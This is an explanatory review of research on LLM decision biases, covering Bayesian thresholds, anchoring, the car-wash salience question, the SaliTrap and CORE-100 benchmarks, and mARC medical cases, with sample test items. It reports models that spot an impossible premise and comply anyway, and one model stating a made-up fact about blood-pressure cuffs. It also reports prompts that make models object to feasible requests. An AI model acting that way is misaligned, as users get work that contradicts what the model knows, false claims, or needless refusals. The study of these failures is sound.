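# Biases of Large Language Models in Decisions: Fixation on Salient Evidence and Poor Handling of Uncertainty and User Goals

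## What a sound decision requires and how a bias is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to users by producing text. People now use LLMs in decisions both as advisers and as agents. For example, a patient seeking advice might describe symptoms to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service launched in early 2026, and ask whether to go to hospital. Agents call software tools and carry out multi-step plans on the user's behalf. In both roles, LLMs repeatedly settle on one striking detail or a familiar explanation, give too little weight to evidence against it, misjudge how uncertain something is, or recommend something that does not follow from what the user cares about.

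Researchers call these errors biases, meaning that they recur in the same direction when measured against a stated standard. The term does not imply that a model has a human-like mind. *CogBias* (2026), a set of test questions for LLMs, likewise uses "cognitive bias" only for behaviour that functionally resembles human bias.

The usual standard comes from decision theory, which splits a decision into a probability (how likely is it that the patient is ill?) and a judgment of value (how bad would each mistake be?). *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that two clinicians can agree on the probability and still recommend different things. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in 2026, it advised some patients with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within a day or two. Fixing such an error requires better diagnostic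 ability if the model cannot recognise an emergency, but different instructions if it recognises the emergency and gives too little weight to the harm of missing it.

### From evidence to a choice

Suppose a doctor asks an LLM whether to start treating a patient for an illness that 10% of similar patients have. That 10% is the prior, the probability before the new evidence. An examination then reveals a finding that is six times as common in people with the illness as in people without it. Six is the finding's likelihood ratio. Bayesian updating, probability theory's rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, a probability of 6/15, or 40%. This is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. Next, a blood test gives a result that is a third as common in people with the illness as in people without it. This lowers the odds to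 2 to 9 and the probability to 2/11, about 18%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 are ill. If the first finding appears in 60% of the ill and 10% of the well, 60 ill patients and 90 well ones have it, so 60 out of 150, or 40%, are ill. If the blood result appears in 20% of the ill and 60% of the well, 12 of those ill patients and 54 of the well ones also have it, so 12 out of 66, or 18%, are ill. The calculation assumes that, among both the ill and the well, having one finding does not change the chance of having the other. Two symptoms that always occur together should therefore be counted as one.

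Now the costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm (treating someone who is well), *M* the cost of a miss (leaving someone ill untreated), and *p* the probability of illness. Treating costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and waiting costs *p* × *M*. Treating is the cheaper option when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, it is 1/4, or 25%. If a miss costs five times as much, it is 1/6, about 17%. With the cost of a false alarm set at 1, the average costs are:

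| Evidence taken into account | Probability of illness | Treat | Wait, if a miss costs 3 | Wait, if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| First finding only | 40% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Both findings | 18% | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

At three to one, the right advice on the full evidence is to wait. An LLM that fixated on the first finding and overlooked the blood test would stay at 40% and recommend treatment. At five to one, treatment is right at both 40% and 18%, so the same mistake would not change the recommendation. A model could also get the probability right and still give bad advice by applying a five-to-one ratio for a patient who would choose three to one. A tester who sees only "treat" or "wait" therefore cannot always tell whether the model mishandled the evidence or the patient's goals.

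Several fields use the same threshold under different names. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) gives the clinician's version, harm / (harm + benefit), where the benefit is what an ill patient gains from treatment. The threshold need not be low. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula to deciding whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal allocation sequence, and its main analysis treats a miss as half as bad as a false alarm, which raises the threshold to two thirds. A prompt in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) works through an example with absolute numbers. At a probability of 30%, with a loss of 20 for a false alarm and 80 for a miss, the average loss is 14 from acting and 24 from holding back. The comparison requires both losses, so the prompt has the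 model first state which, if any, are missing.

Economists usually put the rule in terms of utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person the decision serves. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability, and the sound choice is the option with the highest expected utility. Choosing the lowest expected cost is the same rule with the sign reversed. Utility need not be proportional to money, so someone who must pay rent tomorrow may reasonably prefer a certain 100 dollars to a gamble that pays more on average. The two-option formula counts only the losses from errors, and it needs a second threshold if there is a third option, such as passing the case to a specialist.

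### Reasoning models and conversational models

Results differ considerably by type of model. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers; a conversational model answers more or less directly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 LLMs the same choices between uncertain payoffs and found that the models fell into these two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made similar choices, with correlations above 0.8 between any two of them. So did GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation between models from different groups was typically 0.6 or lower. The reasoning models came much closer to choosing the option with the highest average payoff, and such models are also less prone to several other errors.

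Ge and colleagues looked for the cause in openly published models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the variant of the same size trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference. They suspect the difference arises in the early stage of training, when a model learns from worked examples, because the later stages had no systematic effect.

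The label can describe a setting as well as a product. Users can turn the written-out thinking of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on or off, so a result for "GPT-5.1" is hard to interpret without knowing which setting the testers used.

### Three ways to test for a bias

The most common test gives a model two versions of a prompt that differ only in one feature, which should not affect the decision. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first number. In one item, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media, and the model picks a level from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If the answers differ, the number has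 influenced the model's choice. The score runs from −1 to +1, where zero means no change and a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

A single pair of answers is weak evidence of bias because answers also vary at random. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked options at random. Its average absolute score was 0.54, larger than that of any real LLM in the study, but its signed scores averaged about zero. A shift therefore counts as bias only if it keeps the same direction over many items. A low score can also be misleading, as with the smallest Llama model, which looked fairly unbiased but failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

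A second method compares the model's answer with one the testers computed. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), which concerns LLMs that review program code, uses short evidence cards of known reliability. A card with reliability 0.80 shows a warning in 80% of cases where the condition is present and a clear result in 80% of cases where it is absent. The likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.80/0.20, or 4. A warning should therefore raise the model's estimate that the condition is present from a prior of 50% to 80%, or from a prior of 10% to only 31%. If the model gives a different number, the testers can calculate the size and direction of its error. The test is artificial, since likelihood ratios are rarely given in real cases.

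The remaining method infers a model's priorities from many choices and needs no agreed right answer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) first asks a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, then asks it in a separate conversation to decide whether to treat. If the model treats every patient above 20% and nobody below, it acts as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. Real choices don't follow such an exact cutoff, so the paper fits a statistical model in which the chance of choosing an option *a* is proportional to exp(−*L*(*a*)), where *L*(*a*) is the option's expected loss given the stated probability. The model's revealed preferences are the losses that make the observed choices most likely. The method can estimate only the ratios between these losses, not their absolute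 sizes.

The design has two weaknesses. First, the same choice fits different costs if the underlying probability differs, so the method works only if the model bases its decision on the probability it states. The results changed little when the researchers varied the wording of the question and added noise to the answers. Second, the method measures only consistency, and a model can follow the same cost ratio in every case even if no patient or hospital would accept that ratio.

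### What the general surveys found

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, the most of any survey, using 30,000 tests across 200 management scenarios. Each bias appeared in at least some models, mostly in the same direction as in humans. Framing, where a change of wording changes the choice, averaged 0.41, and anchoring averaged 0.39. The models date from 2024 or before and include GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series, but no reasoning models of the current kind.

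In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (September 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases. They collected 2.8 million answers to prompts built from 220 scenarios that they wrote with psychologists. The share of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. GPT-4.1, a conversational model, came within a tenth of a percentage point of o4-mini. The study also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because an irrelevant answer counts as not biased.

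Neither survey's results can be assumed to hold for newer models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) ran 30 items from the Malberg set, five for each of six biases, ten times per version on GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, and DeepSeek and Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. Every model still showed anchoring in the same direction as humans. Framing, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for a current belief) and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing course because of what one has already put into it) went the opposite way in every model, but with five items per bias, the reversal is statistically firm only for framing. The reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, but they reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 used under 120 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) per answer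 on average and DeepSeek-R1 about 1,600, so the study does not show what much longer reasoning would do.

### Are these errors really biases?

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues for caution in calling LLMs biased. He treats a bias as a departure from a genuine norm of good reasoning, and he counts a pattern in an LLM as a bias only if it would also be a bias in a person. Psychologists and philosophers have shown that several alleged human biases are not biases, because researchers had judged people by the wrong norm. Thorstad argues that the same defences work at least as well for LLMs, and he applies them to three published claims of LLM bias.

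In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the task is to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The logically correct choice is to turn the ace and the seven, the only cards that could break the rule. Far fewer than one person in ten does so, and Chinchilla, an LLM from 2022, also did poorly, with a marked tendency to turn the two. But if the aim is to learn whether aces and twos go together at all, and both are rare, then the ace and the two are the most informative cards, so the common choice of those cards is a sensible answer to this slightly different question.

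Another alleged bias concerns GPT-3, which Lin and Ng trained in 2023 on descriptions of drug pairs, 85.2% of which described no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to spread its guesses evenly over the five possible labels, but GPT-3 favoured "no interaction". Thorstad replies that it should, because the prior is the best guess when there is no other information. The last alleged bias is anchoring in Codex and CodeGen, two older models for writing code. When Jones and Steinhardt put a tempting but wrong solution at the top of the prompt, the models' answers got worse and reused parts of it. Thorstad points out that the planted code resembled a correct solution and sometimes opened with lines of one, and that it is reasonable for models trained mostly on honest prompts to treat what they are shown as relevant.

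The drug reply is the most convincing, but Thorstad goes slightly too far in adding that GPT-3, if anything, relied too little on the prior. The published scores imply that the model answered "no interaction" 72% of the time after the full training set, which is consistent with that claim, but almost 98% of the time after 100 examples, well above the prior of 85%. The reply on code explains the error, but a programmer who pastes in a faulty draft still gets worse code back, however reasonable the model's presumption was on average.

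Thorstad also borrows a more general argument from Dasgupta and colleagues, who ran the card test on Chinchilla. The argument is that if minds and machines built so differently show the same pattern, it is more likely to be a rational response than a shared mistake. This argument is weak for LLMs because they learn from human writing, so their agreement with humans is not independent evidence. Malberg and colleagues expect human biases to enter LLMs through that writing. The newer models in Kraishan's study also no longer share most of the patterns with humans.

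Thorstad also does not claim to have shown that LLMs in general are unbiased. His three cases concern models that were already old by 2025, and in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) judged one bias both real and undesirable. Talboy and Fuller (2023) had found that LLMs, like people, changed their preferred response to a deadly disease when the same outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved.

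Kraishan defines bias as sensitivity to a feature that should not matter. This definition avoids part of the dispute because it requires no comparison with people, but someone must still decide which features should not matter. Kraishan notes that a chooser who simply maximised the average payoff would show the same reversed loss aversion on those items. If that explains the result, the two versions differ in something that a sound decision should take into account, and the shift is not an error.

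Thorstad's caution applies most to tests whose designers simply declare one answer biased. Knipper and colleagues asked whether a man with tattoos and a baggy designer shirt or a man in formal dress was more likely to be a photographer, and marked "either" as the unbiased answer. But clothing can be evidence, with a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. In another example, they count taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average as bias, which assumes that the user has no reason to avoid risk. The caution applies much less when the prompt supplies the prior, the likelihood ratios and how bad each error is. If a model is given all the numbers from the treatment example, including that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and still answers "treat", it has made a mistake under any of these definitions.

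## Salient details that displace the deciding fact

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The short distance is salient, meaning that it draws attention whether or not it matters. It would be a good reason to walk on most errands, but here an obvious but unstated requirement overrides it.

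Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models the same week, and 42 answered "walk". When each model answered ten more times, five were right every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) and 33 were never right. Correct answers did not always rest on correct reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten repeat runs it made the same argument but recommended walking.

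People also get this question wrong. Of 10,000 people who answered it in an online survey, 71.5% chose "drive", about the same as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. Walking makes sense only if the car is already at the car wash. IBM describes a common objection on social media that the question gives too little information, but the models' explanations for recommending walking were about saving fuel and time and did not usually mention that the car might already be there.

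### How a short distance outweighs the need for the car

The models generally know what they need to answer the question. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version 20 times, and it was wrong every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo concedes that this was a leading question, but the model could hardly have corrected itself without knowing that the car has to be at the car wash.

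Supplying more facts helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 6 times out of 20 when a user profile said that the car was in the driveway, and 17 times out of 20 when an instruction told it to write out the situation, task, action and result in that order. All 17 correct answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong answers described it as getting the person there. The instruction was much less effective inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), it gave 100 correct answers out of 100 on its own with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0 and 6 out of 20 inside two versions of a commercial product's prompt.

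Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how distance and the need for the car together affect whether a model recommends walking or driving to a car wash. They computed the probability that each of seven openly published models would answer "walk" or "drive" at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short way is fine. The preference for walking faded with distance along similar curves for both errands (the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97), even though distance should make no difference when the car has to be there. The need for the car only lowered the curve by roughly the same amount at every distance.

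For example, when the destination was 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B's odds of "walk" over "drive" were about 4,400 to 1 for getting coffee and 130 to 1 for going to the car wash. Needing the car cut the odds by a factor of about 33, but the model still strongly favoured walking. It did not switch to driving until the car wash was 2 kilometres away.

One of the seven models, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question because its preference for walking was already weak, even for coffee 10 metres away. Li and colleagues had the models answer without writing anything first, so their curves describe immediate answers. In Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B was right in only one of ten runs.

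### Impossible tasks full of numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for the same error on a larger scale in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Their test set, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that sound like everyday planning problems but rest on an impossible premise. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel, and what the trips cost. The sand would run straight out of the funnel. Unlike the car-wash question, these requests offer no correct option, so the model has to point out the problem and stop.

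| Kind of trap | Requests | Example | Claude Opus 4.7 avoided | GPT-5.5 avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying sand in an open funnel | 30.3% | 52.8% |
| Unsuitable environment | 164 | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Violation of time or biology | 301 | Studying tomorrow to raise last week's exam score | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| Violation of a rule | 485 | Paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens | 63.1% | 46.4% |

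Experts wrote the starting examples and an LLM expanded them. Other LLMs checked that each request still contained the impossibility, that no one could answer it while ignoring the impossibility, and that it sounded natural. Then Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it. If the model spotted the impossibility, an LLM rewrote the request to hide it better. A request became a candidate for the final set if the model failed, the wording was natural enough, and the failure recurred in most of five further runs.

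An LLM judge sorted the answers into five groups. A "strict pass" identifies the problem early and declines the task. "Sycophantic compliance" mentions the problem early but carries out the task. In a "CoT hijacked" answer (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning), the model starts the calculation before identifying the problem. A "hard fail" never mentions the problem, and a "refusal" declines the task without showing any understanding of why. Only strict passes count as avoiding the trap.

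Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 avoided between 41% and 46%. The other eight, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each avoided less than 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these rates do not measure how often the models would fail in everyday use, since the requests were included because leading models had failed them. This disadvantages the four models whose failures determined the selection, so the lead of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 over most of the others may be understated. Claude Opus 4.7 also rewrote and judged requests during construction, which could have raised or lowered its score.

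The scoring is also strict. An answer that warned the user about the funnel and then calculated the number of trips would count as a failure. Such an answer is muddled but much less harmful than one without the warning.

### Do more numbers make the error worse?

The 12 models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more numbers. This held for all four kinds of trap, and the decline was steepest for missing prerequisites. But these were different requests, and those with more numbers may have been harder for other reasons, such as their length. Adding numbers to the same request one at a time would be a stronger test.

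Wu and colleagues describe the trend with a signal-competition model, in which evidence of the trap competes with the pull of the numbers. The odds that an LLM avoids the trap in a request with *m* numbers are

exp(*μ* − *λ*₁ − … − *λₘ*),

where *μ* is the strength of the evidence for the trap and each *λ* is the pull of one number. Every number therefore multiplies the odds by exp(−*λ*). Suppose an LLM would avoid a certain trap 75% of the time if the request contained no numbers, which is odds of 3 to 1, and each number has a pull of 0.2. Six numbers, the average in SaliTrap, would multiply the odds by 0.30 and lower the probability to 47%. In Bayesian terms, an irrelevant number should have a likelihood ratio of 1, but here each one acts like evidence against the trap with a ratio of 0.82.

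The formula implies a decline only because it is built on the assumption that no number ever helps, so it restates the trend without explaining it. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities in the walking and driving curves directly, so those curves are better evidence that cues and requirements add up in this way.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

In many SaliTrap failures, the model mentioned the problem and then did the task anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of cases after recognising the trap, but this figure is misleading because it excludes every answer that identified the trap and stopped. The numerator counts answers that identified the trap early and complied, and the denominator adds only those that identified it late.

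The published rates allow a correction. GLM-5.1 noticed early and complied in 44.0% of its answers, noticed and stopped in 27.1%, and noticed late in about 7%. The share that complied after noticing is therefore 56% (44.0 out of 78.1), or 62% if the late ones are left out. The correction matters more for Claude Opus 4.7, lowering its figure from 53% to between 17% and 20%.

To find out whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge, Wu and colleagues retested Claude 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 on the cases where they had complied sycophantically. When asked only whether the premise was feasible, without the task, the models passed in 90% to 97% of these cases. They did about equally well when given the task and told that it contained an impossible premise. When told only that it might contain one, three of the models passed in 90% to 99% of cases, but Claude passed in only 60%.

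Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. This is almost true by definition for the answers they tested, because those answers had already mentioned the problem. The experiment left out answers that never mentioned it, where missing knowledge is most likely, and covered only about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's quick corrections on the car-wash question suggest that the conclusion may also hold for answers that miss the problem entirely, but this is only one question, and its facts are very familiar.

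The team also tried placing one of three warnings before every request, using two models:

| Warning | GLM-5.1: avoided | GLM-5.1: hard fail | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: avoided | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: hard fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check whether the tools and conditions meet the task's basic requirements; if not, say so and stop | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| State in one sentence whether the task is feasible, then explain and stop, or continue | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
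| The question may contain a hidden premise that is impossible, so read it critically | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

The open-ended check worked best. Wu and colleagues suspect that the rigid two-step format sometimes produced a perfunctory verdict that had no effect on the rest of the answer. The hard-fail results support this, since the two-step format almost eliminated hard fails but avoided the fewest traps of the three. Even with the best warning, GLM-5.1 failed on about 42% of the requests, and in nearly all of those it must have raised the problem at some point. The warnings helped the models notice a problem much more than they helped them act on it.

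### Warnings can make a model too cautious

Every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score. Someone who asks how many trips it takes to move sand with a bucket wants a number, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the warnings would interfere with answering such a question.

Li and colleagues test for this problem with CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of short, nearly identical scenarios in which a hidden requirement applies to only one scenario in each pair. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right choice. The car-wash question could have a similar partner in which the user only wants to buy a gift card there, so walking is fine. A model that has learned to say "drive" would get the original right and the partner wrong. The test's score, called selectivity, is how often a model gives the answer the requirement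 calls for when the requirement applies, minus how often it gives that same answer when the requirement doesn't apply. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the requirement scores 0.

| Model | Met the requirement when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it did not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
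| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models tested were more likely to apply a requirement that was absent than to miss one that was present. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the scenarios were selected based on agreement among the same raters.

Prompts similar to the SaliTrap warnings helped little here. Li and colleagues tried three on four models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically significant improvement, a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 when it broke down the goal. When GPT-5.4 listed the conditions, its accuracy did not change in cases where the requirement applied, but it applied requirements that were absent 5 percentage points more often. A fourth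 prompt, to imagine that the most important resource was unavailable, raised the rate of that error by 31 percentage points in DeepSeek-R1.

These models were already nearly perfect where the requirement applied, so the prompts could improve little but do a lot of harm. On tasks where models miss most of the problems, a feasibility check could still be worthwhile even if it causes some unnecessary objections. But the SaliTrap gains are an upper limit on the benefit, and calculating the net effect requires results on feasible requests.

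In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues showed that adding irrelevant text to a self-contained problem could easily lead LLMs to wrong answers. In the CORE-100 scenarios, however, adding an irrelevant clause, such as a remark about the couch's light grey cover, made almost no difference to any of the ten models. The details that cause errors seem to be those that suggest an answer. In a larger set of scenarios by the CORE-100 team, average accuracy across 14 models rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading cue became weaker, for example when the car wash was 2 miles away instead of 50 metres.

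### Do the newest models still fail?

As of July 2026, some leading models still made the car-wash error on similar questions. On the CORE-100 scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 met the requirement in almost every scenario in the set. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models on the original question, 22 said "walk" and 12 said "drive". The question was famous by then, so some models may have learned the answer from its publicity.

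Newer models do very well on easy questions in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and those five models averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers together, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

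Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that models had got wrong, but their criterion was much easier to meet than SaliTrap's. A question qualified if any of five models, including the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The high scores therefore do not contradict the SaliTrap results. They are also weak evidence about hidden requirements in particular, because 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception and only 4 of the 136 families test common sense and basic physics.

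SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions that includes many trick questions, provides similar evidence. Its creators have crossed out their statement that people outperform every model tested, though their human baseline of 83.7% comes from only nine people. Overall, the newest models are probably less prone to the car-wash error than those of early 2026, but it is unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra and its closest rivals still make it.

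### Anchoring on numbers

The numbers in SaliTrap lead a model to solve the wrong problem, but a number can also distort the answer to the right one through anchoring. Knipper and colleagues give the example of a person who reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and then has to guess the state's population. An answer in the hundreds of thousands would be far too close to 130,000, because Florida has more than 20 million inhabitants.

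A simple measure of the effect compares the answers to two versions of a question that differ only in the number mentioned:

(estimate after high number − estimate after low number) / (high number − low number).

Suppose a homeowner asks an LLM what a roof repair should cost and mentions once hearing a figure of $9,000. The model estimates $6,500. If the homeowner mentions $3,000 instead, the model estimates $5,000. The estimates differ by $1,500 and the mentioned figures by $6,000, so the effect is 1,500/6,000, or 0.25. An effect of 0 would mean the figure had no influence, and an effect of 1 would mean the estimate changed by as much as the figure did.

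In a 2025 study, Knipper and colleagues measured a different quantity, how often models gave an anchored answer. They wrote templates such as one in which a craftsman wants to know the average weight of a tool. They filled each template with 25 combinations of words and numbers and presented every combination at five levels of detail, which made 5,000 anchoring prompts. Phi-4 gave an anchored answer in 32% of cases and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini in 46%. QwQ-32B-preview, an early reasoning model, did little better than Phi-4, at 30.5%. Every version of the prompts contained the anchor, so some of these answers may reflect ignorance of the true value. The tests by Malberg and colleagues and by Kraishan are better evidence that the number itself shifts the answer, because they compared prompts with and without an anchor.

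A model is sometimes right to move its estimate towards a number the user mentions. If the homeowner's 9,000 dollars is a quote from a local roofer who has seen the damage, it is good evidence of the price and should influence the estimate. If it is a neighbour's bill for a different kind of roof, it should count for much less. A model often cannot tell which it is, because users tend to mention a figure without saying where it came from. Someone who wants an independent estimate can leave the figure out of the prompt.

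## Fixation on a familiar explanation

An LLM can anchor on an explanation as well as on a number. When symptoms usually have one cause, a model may stick with that cause even if another fact in the case rules it out. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and gets in the way of a better one. Abraham Luchins described the effect in people in 1942, and several recent studies have tested LLMs for it using medical cases.

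### The patient without a brain

For their preprint *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote mARC (medical abstraction and reasoning corpus), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. In one question, a lethargic 40-year-old has no brain because of an invented "Nobrain syndrome". He takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely, and a recording of his brain waves lacks a normal rhythm. The right answer is to ask for more history. The other options are a scan for a brain bleed, a scan for a stroke, another brain-wave recording, and treatment to reverse the blood thinner. GPT-4o chose to reverse the blood thinner, citing a suspected brain bleed.

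Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, set out the logic of this example:

1. The cue is that a patient on blood thinners has become less alert.
2. The default rule is to suspect a brain bleed in such a patient. A default rule holds only as long as nothing overrides it.
3. The blocking fact is that this patient has no brain.
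4. A brain bleed requires a brain, so the patient cannot have one.
5. The default rule therefore fails, the cause of the lethargy is still unknown, and the doctor needs more information.

A patient without a brain cannot have a brain bleed, so in Bayesian terms the blocking fact has a likelihood ratio of 0 for a bleed. It reduces any prior odds to 0, however strongly the blood thinners point to a bleed. GPT-4o answered as if the ratio were close to 1.

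Other mARC questions change a familiar threshold. In one, a man who has lived all his life on a space station normally has a blood pressure of about 90/60. He appears to be asleep, with a slow pulse and a reading of 75/59, and the right first step is to try to wake him. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Seeking more information is an option in 53 of the 100 questions, so a model that generally prefers that option could gain points without noticing any blocking fact.

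The questions are deliberately odd, and some are debatable. In one, a boy was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow, and a nurse has measured a very low blood pressure on the right arm. OpenAI's o1 chose to repeat the measurement on his forehead, and its answer included the false statement that special cuffs exist for this. Kim and colleagues treat the nurse's reading as untrustworthy because of the amputation, but a cuff normally goes on the upper arm, which the boy still has. They concede that they have not formally shown that the questions specifically measure the Einstellung effect.

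### Newer models caught up with physicians on mARC

Five physicians took the test online and averaged 66%. The best models in the original 2025 study did worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 50%, and o1 scored 48%. Several other models scored no better than chance.

In January 2026, Shidara and colleagues reported results for newer models, each at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average, 75% over 15 runs, but neither it nor GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the physicians. Because there were only five physicians, their average is uncertain (95% confidence interval 55% to 75%), and we cannot tell from this study whether Claude is better than doctors at these questions. The physicians also had a limit of two hours, or 72 seconds per question. The questions have been public since February 2025,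 so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

Shidara and colleagues looked separately at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right (correct in at least 11 of 15 runs) on 11 of these questions and reliably wrong on five. The five best models were reliably right on 55% to 70% of them. Shidara and colleagues take this as evidence that strong reasoning models can avoid the fixation where people are most prone to it.

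But chance alone would produce such a set of questions. If every question were equally hard and each physician had a 66% chance of getting it right, there would be about 22 questions that at least three of the five got wrong, and the physicians would average 35% on those. The actual figures were 20 questions and 36%. The physicians may just have made random errors on many of these questions, so the models' success on them is weak evidence about human fixation. The models' rise from about 50% to 75% on the whole test is better evidence that they have improved.

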